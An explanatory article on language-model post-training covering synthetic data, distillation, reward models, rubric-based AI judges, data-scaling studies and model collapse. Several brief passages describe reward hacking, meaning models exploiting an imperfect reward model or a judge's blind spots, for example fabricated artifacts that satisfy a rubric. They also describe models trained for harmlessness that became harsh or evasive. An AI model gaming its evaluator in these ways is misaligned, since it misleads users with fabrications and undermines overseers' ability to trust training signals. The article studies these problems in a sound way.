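# Is Language Model Post-Training Reaching a Data Ceiling, and Can AI Judges Replace Human Ones?

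## What data does post-training use, and what would a ceiling mean?

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training instills that tendency with comparatively little text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenThoughts 3, a large public dataset for post-training, has about 10 billion tokens, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook.

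In 2022, people wrote most of the example answers in post-training data and made most of the judgments. Models now do much of both. Data produced wholly or partly by an AI model is called synthetic data. Its spread raises the questions of whether models can keep improving on data from other models, and whether a model's judgment of a response, especially of its style and tone, can replace a person's. The term "data ceiling" bears on both questions and refers to several quite different situations.

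### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert's chapter includes a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibit called "Mysteries of the Ancient World", each from a different culture and period, with a few lines on its history and puzzling origins. The prompt is a useful test case because it has many good answers and no single correct one.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Someone writes a good reply to a prompt, and training adjusts the model to make each successive token of that reply more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write such replies for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others because people rarely sent the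 older GPT-3 prompts phrased as instructions.

Today a stronger model usually writes the reply. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. In the older, stricter sense, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher picked. Lambert judges that replies from strong models are now better than what most human writers can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Models also write prompts by varying seed examples, so a training pair may contain no human-written sentences.

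An example reply shows one good answer but not what makes another answer worse. Preference data provide that comparison by recording which of two or more responses to a prompt a judge thought better. To collect them, the fine-tuned model writes several replies to a prompt and the judge ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings are called human feedback if people make them and AI feedback if a language model does. A language model that scores responses or chooses between them is called an AI judge.

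No one can rank every reply the model will ever write, so developers train a reward model, which learns from the preference data to give any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}$$

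If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen by the judge. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the chosen response scored 1 higher than the other and about 1.31 if it scored 1 lower. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero.

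The formula treats disagreement as chance. Two people who chose independently at odds of 73 to 27 would agree with each other about 61% of the time; the InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Because each response has only one score, the formula cannot distinguish two groups of readers with consistent but opposing preferences from one group that chooses inconsistently. This matters more when judging tone than when judging arithmetic. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), still uses the same mathematics, since its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry reward model (*InstructionCP*, 2024).

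In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to the curator instead of copying a supplied one, receives a score for each, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. For InstructGPT, the reward model scored replies to about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its fine-tuned starting point. Without a constraint like this, training can optimize an imperfect score so far that the score rises while true quality falls, a problem called over-optimization.

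If the curator had asked for a proof-of-purchase calculator in Python or the answer to a math problem, a program could have scored the response by running unit tests or comparing it with a known answer. A score produced this way is called a verifiable reward. No program can verify a list of mysterious artifacts, so for prompts like that developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt and often written by a language model, that an AI judge uses to grade the response. The rubric for the museum prompt has five hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts and a different culture for each, and five looser principles about clarity, engaging language and consistent format. *PaperGym* (2026) lists two weaknesses of this approach: it takes several calls to the judge for every response, and the model in training can exploit the judge's blind spots.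 The museum rubric has a visible blind spot because none of its items plainly requires that the artifacts exist. The nearest is a principle about communicating information "clearly and accurately", and a fluent response about invented artifacts could satisfy all five hard rules.

| Step | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the response | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2022 | Customers, contractors | Contractors | No separate judge |
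| Fine-tuning, 2026 | People, and models varying seed examples | Mostly a stronger or specialist model | Automatic checks and AI judges, as filters |
| Preferences, 2022 | Customers, contractors | The model in training | Contractors |
| Preferences, 2026 | People and models | One or several models | AI judges; people at laboratories that pay for them |
| Reinforcement learning, 2022 | Customers | The model in training | A reward model built on human choices |
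| Reinforcement learning, 2026 | People and models | The model in training | Automatic checks, AI judges with rubrics, reward models |

### From contractors to specialist teachers

Models first replaced people in judging harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful answers. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts that invite harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to criticize its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution", and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They ran this cycle four times per prompt. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten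 answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage produced preference data. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. Bai and colleagues then gave a feedback model both answers and a principle, as a multiple-choice question. They used the probability it assigned to each answer as the label, so a 70% probability for answer A became a label of 0.7 rather than 1. They combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

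People therefore still supplied every judgment of helpfulness. Crowdworkers also did the final comparison, and found the new models significantly more harmless than models that had learned from human labels alone. The comparison was not quite even, because these workers were told to mark evasive answers down, while earlier workers had simply picked the more harmless answer, which tended to reward evasion. Over-optimization also appeared early. With too much training, the models grew harsh or padded their replies to hostile prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

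AI feedback on general quality arrived a year later. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued in *UltraFeedback* that limited time, labor and human capability kept preference datasets small or narrow. They took 63,967 instructions from public datasets, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labeled test sets. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but those comparisons came from the same collections as three of the test sets. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the gain was 0.1 percentage points.

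By mid-2024, the published recipes had largely stopped using human writing but still relied on human rankings. Nathan Lambert, the textbook's author, described preferences in his newsletter Interconnects as the only human data left in the new standard pipeline, and estimated that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on them for its Llama 3.1 models. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards central to the recipe.

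Several leading recipes of 2026 add a further step, in which the developer trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then uses them all to teach a single student model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced this as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student writes the response and the relevant teacher scores each token. In a common version, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gave a token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 10% and the student 40%, the score is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this procedure, using more than ten teachers according to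 *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Smaller projects also use it. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for semiconductor engineering that learns from four teachers.

These teachers are often the developer's own models, and in the larger recipes they gained much of their skill through reinforcement learning, so this kind of distillation doesn't necessarily mean copying a rival's product. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among the 2026 models whose published recipes don't use this scheme. In the same conversation, Lambert makes a well-informed guess that some human preference data is still used but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part.

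### Four meanings of a data ceiling

Suppose the museum assistant stops getting better. Its developer might say that it had hit a data ceiling and mean any of the following.

1. The supply has run out or become too costly. There are no more curators' questions to collect, or no money to pay curators to answer and rank them.
2. Each further example adds less. More sample exhibits are to be had, and they help, but the ten-thousandth helps far less than the hundredth did.
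3. The student cannot pass its source. It has absorbed what this teacher can offer on these prompts.
4. The judge can no longer tell better from worse. The model sometimes writes a superior exhibit, and nothing in the training signal picks it out.

Any item on the list could explain a flat line on a benchmark, and the remedies have little in common. A developer who is short of labels can buy more, but money won't fix a judge that prefers confident fabrications, and a better judge won't help a developer who has run out of prompts.

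Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. A laboratory can therefore exhaust its budget for human judgments while AI judgments remain practically unlimited, but neither price measures how much another label would improve the model. A shortage of real prompts may also matter less than it seems. In *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models trained on just 64 generated questions achieved most of the improvement that real data gave. They gained 7.3 points in mathematics, 6.3 in code and 6.8 in instruction following, compared with 8.4, 6.1 and 8.5 with real data.

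Student models can gain little from more answers to the same problems and still improve with a different training recipe. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares students trained on one correct teacher response to each of 8,739 math problems with students trained on every correct response, 57,380 in all. For four of the five students, scores on MATH500, a standard test, differed by at most 1.3 points. The fifth, Gemma-2-2B, scored 23.2% with the larger set and 18.0% with the smaller one. A different recipe, which used 10,897 examples and reused responses from the teacher's own reinforcement learning, beat both versions for three of the five students and raised one of them from about 51% to 54.6%.

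A curve can also flatten while much remains to be found. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had AI models read the same code repeatedly and counted the problems that at least one reading caught. The count flattened as readings accumulated, but the averaging method guarantees that each reading adds no more than the one before. A model that returns the same verdict every time also produces a perfectly flat curve.

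The idea that a student cannot pass its source has a more exact form. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, define a source ceiling: the best test performance a student can reach while the set of questions and the teacher both stay fixed. They model accuracy after $r$ teacher responses per question as

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

where $P_\infty$ is the source ceiling, $A$ sets the size of the initial shortfall and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it closes. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four responses per question would halve the shortfall left after one, and halving it again would take sixteen. The formula holds diminishing returns and the source ceiling apart: the first is the slope and the second is the level that the curve approaches. A new teacher or new questions can move the level.

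The source ceiling is also distinct from the teacher's own score. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the students were still clearly below their teachers at the largest budget. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the student's error at its best point was nearly proportional to the teacher's remaining error, so the two are related but need not be equal. *MOPD* (2026), a study of the Xiaomi method, found that the final student matched or exceeded the corresponding specialist teacher on most benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the student even less dependent on the teacher because, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out, a model that explores for itself is not limited to imitating fixed teacher outputs. A student that stops improving under one teacher is therefore weak evidence that post-training as a whole has stalled.

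A judge that fails to recognize good answers can stop progress even while a model still produces plenty of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines: whether a correct answer appears anywhere among a model's attempts, and whether the selection procedure returns it. As the number of attempts grew, a correct answer appeared among them more often, but the rate of correct selections leveled off because the attempts clustered on the same answer, which was not always right. The study covers selection among finished answers rather than training, but a training signal has the same problem if it cannot identify the good attempts.

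Sometimes the training signal is misleading. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined the student responses that a teacher's token-by-token scores ranked highest before training began. Its examples include replies that repeat a single string almost from beginning to end and never reach a readable answer, yet rank in the top tenth. These examples don't show how common such replies are, but they do show that a developer could have unlimited prompts, a student with room to improve, and a teacher that solves the problems coherently on its own, and still train on a signal that rewards the wrong text.

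## Does more data from a stronger model keep improving a weaker one?

More data from a stronger model usually helps as long as it adds something new, and new questions help more than further answers to old ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science problems with known answers, where researchers can generate large numbers of examples and easily score the weaker model on test questions.

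Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways to enlarge a synthetic dataset: source expansion, which adds questions or another teacher, and fixed-source synthesis, which collects more responses to the same questions from the same teacher. Earlier scaling studies typically added questions to enlarge their datasets, so their curves mix the effect of new questions with the effect of more text.

### More answers to the same questions

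To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues took 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics training questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level exam questions. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the main teacher and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a weaker alternative. The students were two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each question, the teacher wrote responses until 32 had reached the correct final answer. Another model compared each response with the answer key, and the researchers discarded those that failed. This procedure is known as rejection sampling. They then fine-tuned students on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct responses per question, with three training runs per setting. Each student answered every test question eight times, and its score was the average share of correct answers. These are the scores at the two largest budgets:

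| Teacher | Student | Mathematics, 16 responses | Mathematics, 32 responses | Physics, 16 responses | Physics, 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

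The last sixteen responses per question added 1.6 to 2.6 points when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the teacher, but at most 0.9 when Qwen2.5-72B was. With the Qwen teacher, the Llama student had stopped improving in both subjects. Differences of a few tenths of a point are within the variation between training runs.

The stronger teacher therefore raised both its students' scores at a given budget and the highest scores they could reach. The scores of the weaker teacher's students leveled off about 10 to 13 points below the teacher's own scores of 46.6% in mathematics and 36.5% in physics.

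### Why the curve bends

Guo and colleagues derive their formula for the source ceiling, $P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$, from a simple model of learning. They assume that test performance depends on many small, separate skills, such as a substitution that simplifies an integral or a habit of checking units. A student benefits from a skill as soon as it appears in the training data, and further examples of it add nothing.

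Let $q$ be the probability that a particular skill appears in one round of sampling, where each round draws one new response to every question. The probability that the skill is still missing after $r$ rounds is $(1-q)^r$. A common skill with $q = 0.5$ has a 6% chance of being missing after four rounds. A rare one with $q = 0.01$ has an 85% chance of being missing after 16 rounds and a 72% chance after 32. The ceiling exists because some skills have $q = 0$, meaning the teacher never uses them on these questions, so no amount of sampling will supply them.

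After a few rounds, nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from rare skills, so the speed of further progress depends on how many rare skills there are. Guo and colleagues assume that the density of skills, weighted by how much each adds to the test score, is close to $c\,q^{\alpha-1}$ when $q$ is small. For small $q$, $(1-q)^r$ is close to $e^{-rq}$. Adding up the missing skills gives

$$P_\infty - P(r) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-rq}\,c\,q^{\alpha-1}\,dq = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,r^{-\alpha}$$

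Substituting $u = rq$ in the second step takes $r$ out of the integral as the factor $r^{-\alpha}$. The remaining factor, $c\,\Gamma(\alpha)$, is the constant $A$ in the formula, since the gamma function $\Gamma$ has a fixed value for any given $\alpha$.

Repeated sampling alone produces diminishing returns. The assumption about rare skills determines how fast they diminish. If all skills were about equally common, the shortfall would shrink exponentially and the curve would flatten much sooner.

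As an invented example, suppose $P_\infty = 0.45$, $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Accuracy is 30% with one response per question, 37.5% with four and 41.25% with sixteen, so the gap to the 45% ceiling shrinks from 15 points to 7.5 and then 3.75. Getting within one point of the ceiling would take 225 responses per question, or about 412,000 training examples for 1,833 questions. That is about 14 times as much data as sixteen responses per question, for a gain of 2.75 points.

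The experiments provide stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for a particular ceiling. Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to budgets of up to 16 responses and used it to predict the score at 32. Across the eight combinations of teacher, student and subject, the average error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.85 for assuming no change after 16 and 0.54 for a straight line drawn against the logarithm of $r$. The straight line has no ceiling. When $\alpha$ is small, the formula is nearly a straight line on that scale, so quite different ceilings can fit the same measurements. Testing more responses would help to distinguish them, but doubling the number would have exceeded the researchers' computing budget.

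### Choosing the next example

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between collecting new questions and collecting more answers to the same ones. Guo and colleagues compared using a quarter, half and all of their questions while keeping the total number of training examples equal. At the smallest budget, for instance, they compared four responses to each of a quarter of the questions with one response to every question. In physics, using all the questions worked best at every budget. In mathematics, the number of questions made no difference at the smallest budget, but using all of them gave the best results as the budget grew.

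They repeated the comparison on a much larger collection of mixed science and engineering questions, using responses from DeepSeek-V3.1 to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding new questions with one response each improved the model much more than adding responses to a fixed set of 80,000 or 160,000 questions, which produced only small gains. The gap widened up to 320,000 examples, the largest total at which they compared the two methods.

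When real questions run out, a model can write more. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote new questions based on the existing ones, producing a set about four times as large. Student models did better with this set when each question still had the same number of responses, but they were also training on about four times as many examples. When the total number of examples was equal, extra answers to the original questions worked better than synthetic questions, so the apparent benefit of the synthetic questions had come from the size of the dataset.

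Changing how the teacher's answers were produced or chosen did not help much either. Guo and colleagues tried sampling with less randomness, deliberately varied answers, prompts that gave the teacher a persona, and corrected versions of wrong solutions, among other methods. Across eight such changes in mathematics, the average effect ranged from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.35.

In physics, removing the correctness check surprisingly raised the student's best score by 0.31 points, even though the share of wrong responses rose from 3.3% to 43.2%. Without the check, the dataset also kept hard questions that the teacher rarely answered correctly, and these may have offset the errors. When the researchers removed the check but kept the questions the same, 15.4% of the responses were wrong and the best score fell by 0.51 points. Both effects are small, so in this setting the choice of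 questions and teacher mattered more than careful filtering.

### Why other scaling studies find different curves

In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model helps less as the amount of training data grows. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Tülu 3, a public dataset of 939,000 prompts with responses, and used it as the teacher. They then trained smaller student models on the same data, with or without the teacher's token probabilities as an additional signal.

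With 10,000 examples, the teacher's signal raised the student's average score on five benchmarks by up to five points over ordinary fine-tuning. With the full dataset, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.5% with the teacher and 51.6% without it. The student's accuracy had not fallen, but the teacher no longer gave it an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher had learned from the same responses as the student, so its probabilities largely repeated information the student already had. When Liu and colleagues switched to a teacher post-trained on broader data, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student's average rose by about four points.

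In the paper's results, the original teacher averaged 66.4%, about 15 points above the student. This gap makes it doubtful that the student can recover most of the teacher's knowledge by itself with enough data, as the paper suggests. The smaller model may lack the capacity to learn everything the larger one did from the same examples.

Distillation also consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on three specialized tasks with about a thousand training examples each: Assamese–English translation, dialogue summarization and school science questions. Results improved further when the student trained first on synthetic examples labeled by the teacher, then on the small human-labeled set.

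Results look more encouraging in other studies, which add new questions as they add data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that draws on about 520,000 web documents about mathematics. One model extracts topics and concepts from the documents and writes questions that combine them, sometimes across several documents. A second model answers the questions. The researchers trained Llama models on up to 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. As the number of examples grew from 3.2 million to 7.4 million, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 54.3% to 60.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 66.1% to 71.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

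Their paper is often relevant to claims about a data ceiling because its abstract says that improvement levels off near 300 billion tokens. That figure is an extrapolation to about 67 times the largest dataset they trained on. It comes from the curve

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^\beta} + E$$

where $L$ is the error rate after $D$ training tokens, $D_l$ represents what the model had already learned in pretraining, $E$ is the error that remains however much data is added, and $B$ and $\beta$ set the size and speed of the improvement. The curve predicted the results at 7.4 million examples well.

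Its predictions become hard to believe at much larger amounts of data. At one trillion tokens, it predicts 83.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 82.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. At four trillion, it predicts 84.4% and 83.2%. There is little reason to expect a smaller Llama model to overtake a larger one given the same data. The fitted ceilings probably reflect small errors in the curves, magnified by extrapolation, as much as any real limit.

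Qin and colleagues also generated questions from a fixed set of 2,000 documents, with up to 150 questions per document and 300,000 in total. Questions that recombined the documents' concepts kept improving the 8-billion-parameter model up to the largest dataset size. Gains leveled off for two other methods, which started from about 6,500 questions extracted from the same documents. One method rephrased the questions, and the other rewrote them for different personas.

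This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' experiments, where synthetic questions did poorly, but the two studies started from different material. A document about mathematics contains many ideas that none of its questions use, whereas Guo and colleagues' model had only existing questions to work from. Qin and colleagues also compared their questions only with other synthetic questions, not with extra answers to the same questions, which worked better in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A source that seems to have no more useful data to offer under one method can therefore still provide plenty under another.

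The most encouraging result comes from chemistry. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and answers without worked reasoning. They then had this specialist write its own reasoning for the questions, kept the complete responses with correct answers, and used them to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The new copy's score on 14 chemistry tasks rose from 19.3 before training to 32.5 as the dataset grew to 360,000 examples, and the researchers saw no sign of saturation.

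The dataset came from a pool of about three million examples, so larger training sets kept adding new problems. The tested sizes also varied only about sevenfold, from 50,000 to 360,000, and a curve that bends slowly can look almost straight over that range.

The chemistry specialist used as the teacher was no larger than its student and scored 29.6 on the tasks, below the student's final score. Filtering can explain part of the student's higher score, because the student was trained only on the specialist's successful attempts. Tu and colleagues also report that the 8-billion-parameter specialist taught an 8-billion-parameter student better than a 14-billion-parameter model did. Size is thus a poor guide to a teacher's usefulness on a particular task.

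The studies measured growth in different things:

| Study | What grew | What stayed fixed | Largest size tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Responses per question | Questions and teacher | 32 per question | Diminishing returns |
| Guo and colleagues, mixed sciences | Questions, one response each | Teacher | 320,000 examples | Clear gains, well ahead of extra responses |
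| Liu and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Teacher trained on the same data | 939,000 examples | Teacher's advantage disappears |
| Qin and colleagues | Questions from web documents | Models that write and answer the questions | 7.4 million examples | Still improving |
| Tu and colleagues | Chemistry questions | Specialist teacher | 360,000 examples | Still improving |

### Limits that more examples don't remove

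Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason to expect more from a better source than from a larger dataset. They bound the gap between a model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic examples it trained on. In simplified notation, the expected gap is at most

$$C\,[\,d(D, D_M) + d(D_M, D_{gen})\,] + K\sqrt{\frac{-\Delta I + R}{n}}$$

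Here $D$ is the distribution of the real task, $D_M$ is the distribution of the teacher's output, and $D_{gen}$ is the distribution of the dataset after prompting and filtering. The distance $d$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The number of synthetic examples is $n$, and $C$ and $K$ depend on the loss function and the network.

The information gain $\Delta I$ is the information the teacher adds to the data beyond what was already in the prompt. The remaining quantities, grouped as $R$, cover how much the trained model retains about the sources of its data, the uncertainty in the teacher's contribution, and losses from prompting and filtering.

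The number of examples appears only under the square root, so quadrupling it halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged, if everything else stays the same. When the teacher's output differs from the real task, generating more of it cannot bring the bound to zero. A teacher closer to the task, or better prompts and filters, can lower the first term, and a teacher that adds more information lowers the second.

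This agrees with Guo and colleagues' results but doesn't prove that a student must reach a plateau. The student could do much better than the upper bound. The bound also assumes that examples are independent, and repeated answers to one question aren't. Gan and Liu tested the theory on artificial clusters of points and found that synthetic data helped more when the generator included more clusters that were missing from the real sample. They lacked the computing resources to test it on real language models.

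A model can also outperform the model that generated some of its training data, if it trains on other data too. The evidence for this comes from pretraining. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary web text and text that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had rewritten as tutorials, tables and other formats. Rewrites made up 32% of the mixture. The larger model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 test sources, using about a tenth as much training compute.

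Averaged over all 16 sources, the rewriter still scored slightly better than the model trained on a mixture of natural text and rewrites, at 0.972 bits per byte against 0.983 (lower is better). A model trained only on natural text scored 1.061, so the rewrites were useful even though they came from a much smaller model. A model trained only on rewrites did worse than the one trained on the mixture. These results support combining synthetic and natural text, but provide much weaker evidence about a student trained only on its teacher's output.

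### From imitating style to learning to reason

In 2023, the main worry about distillation was that it produced convincing imitations without much substance. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's output. Human raters liked these models because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, but automatic tests showed that they were less factual than ChatGPT. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer closely resembles ChatGPT's in style but is completely wrong.

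More imitation data made the models' style more like ChatGPT's. But models trained on broad collections of ChatGPT's replies did not improve on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and some got worse. Imitating ChatGPT's restraint did make the models' text less toxic.

The skill-coverage model may explain why style would transfer first. Every reply shows the teacher's tone and layout, while a particular fact may appear in only one reply out of many thousands. The weaker model can therefore copy the style from a few examples, but even a large dataset leaves out most of the facts.

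Later work has focused on reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. A method for solving one equation can apply to many others, so a model learns more from a trace than the answer to one question. When problems have known answers, developers can also remove many failed attempts and measure success without relying on raters who may be impressed by confident writing.

Tu and colleagues' results show that such training can transfer real ability, even between model families. When Qwen3-8B learned from the reasoning of Intern-S1-mini, a science model from another developer, its chemistry score rose from 19.3 to 31.3, a gain that a polished tone would not produce. Across 27 comparisons in chemistry, physics and translation, the students ranked in nearly the same order as their teachers, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

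Students also copied their teachers' weaknesses. One specialist teacher, trained without restrictions on how far it could change, scored 59.7 on the chemistry tasks, but its score on tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding fell from 42.2 to 33.6. Its student reached 40.6 in chemistry and fell to 25.2 on the general tests.

Text that only looks like reasoning is a poor substitute for actual reasoning. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the correct answers and had it write explanations leading to them, then trained a student model on the explanations. The score fell from 29.5 to 6.0 in translation into and out of low-resource languages, but only from 90.2 to 87.9 in physics.

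A training example can also be useful when its final answer is wrong, as Guo and colleagues showed by training student models on physics data with 43% wrong answers. The students may be learning how to set out and work through a problem, which they can learn even from an attempt that ends in a mistake. This blurs the old contrast between style and knowledge, since a habit of checking each step is partly a style of writing and partly a skill.

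The 2023 warning still applies to broad knowledge. In the chemistry experiment, training on 360,000 reasoning traces raised the student model's score by 13 points on the kinds of task it was trained on, but hardly changed its scores on general chemistry benchmarks.

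## How can a model improve when no stronger model exists to teach it?

A model with no stronger teacher can still improve by training on its own output, as long as something separates its better attempts from its worse ones. Answer keys and unit tests do this well, and the model's own judgment does it to a limited degree. A model that trains on its own text without any selection tends to get worse.

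### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence of this decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the articles and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the cycle.

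When later generations trained without any original text, their perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity had been 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations had still learned much of the task. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, and for ten passes instead of five, performance fell only slightly. The generated text could decay badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

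Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a particular dialect word, and each generation of the model writes 1,000 sentences. A generation then has a 37% chance of never using the word, and a successor that learns only from those sentences cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish this loss of rare material, which they call early collapse, from late collapse, in which the output shrinks to a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

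Developers usually keep their old data when they add new data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with replacing the old data, using models of 9 to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement collection was made as large as the accumulated one, so the amount of data alone didn't explain the difference.

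The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simple linear model, where each round of fitting adds some random error. With replacement, every round adds the same amount, so the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is proportional to $n$. With accumulation, the new batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data in round $i$. Its error has $1/i$ of the effect, and its squared error $1/i^2$. The total is then proportional to

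$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first round's if new data replaces the old, and about 1.6 times if data accumulates. If data is replaced but each new collection grows in proportion to the round number, the sum becomes $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit.

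Keeping a good fixed collection in the mix helped even though humans didn't write it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories. But accumulation didn't prevent all damage. In a parallel experiment with images of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. When an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then leveled off, one research group called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, chiefly the deletion of all earlier data,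 but they still regard the loss of rare material as a real danger.

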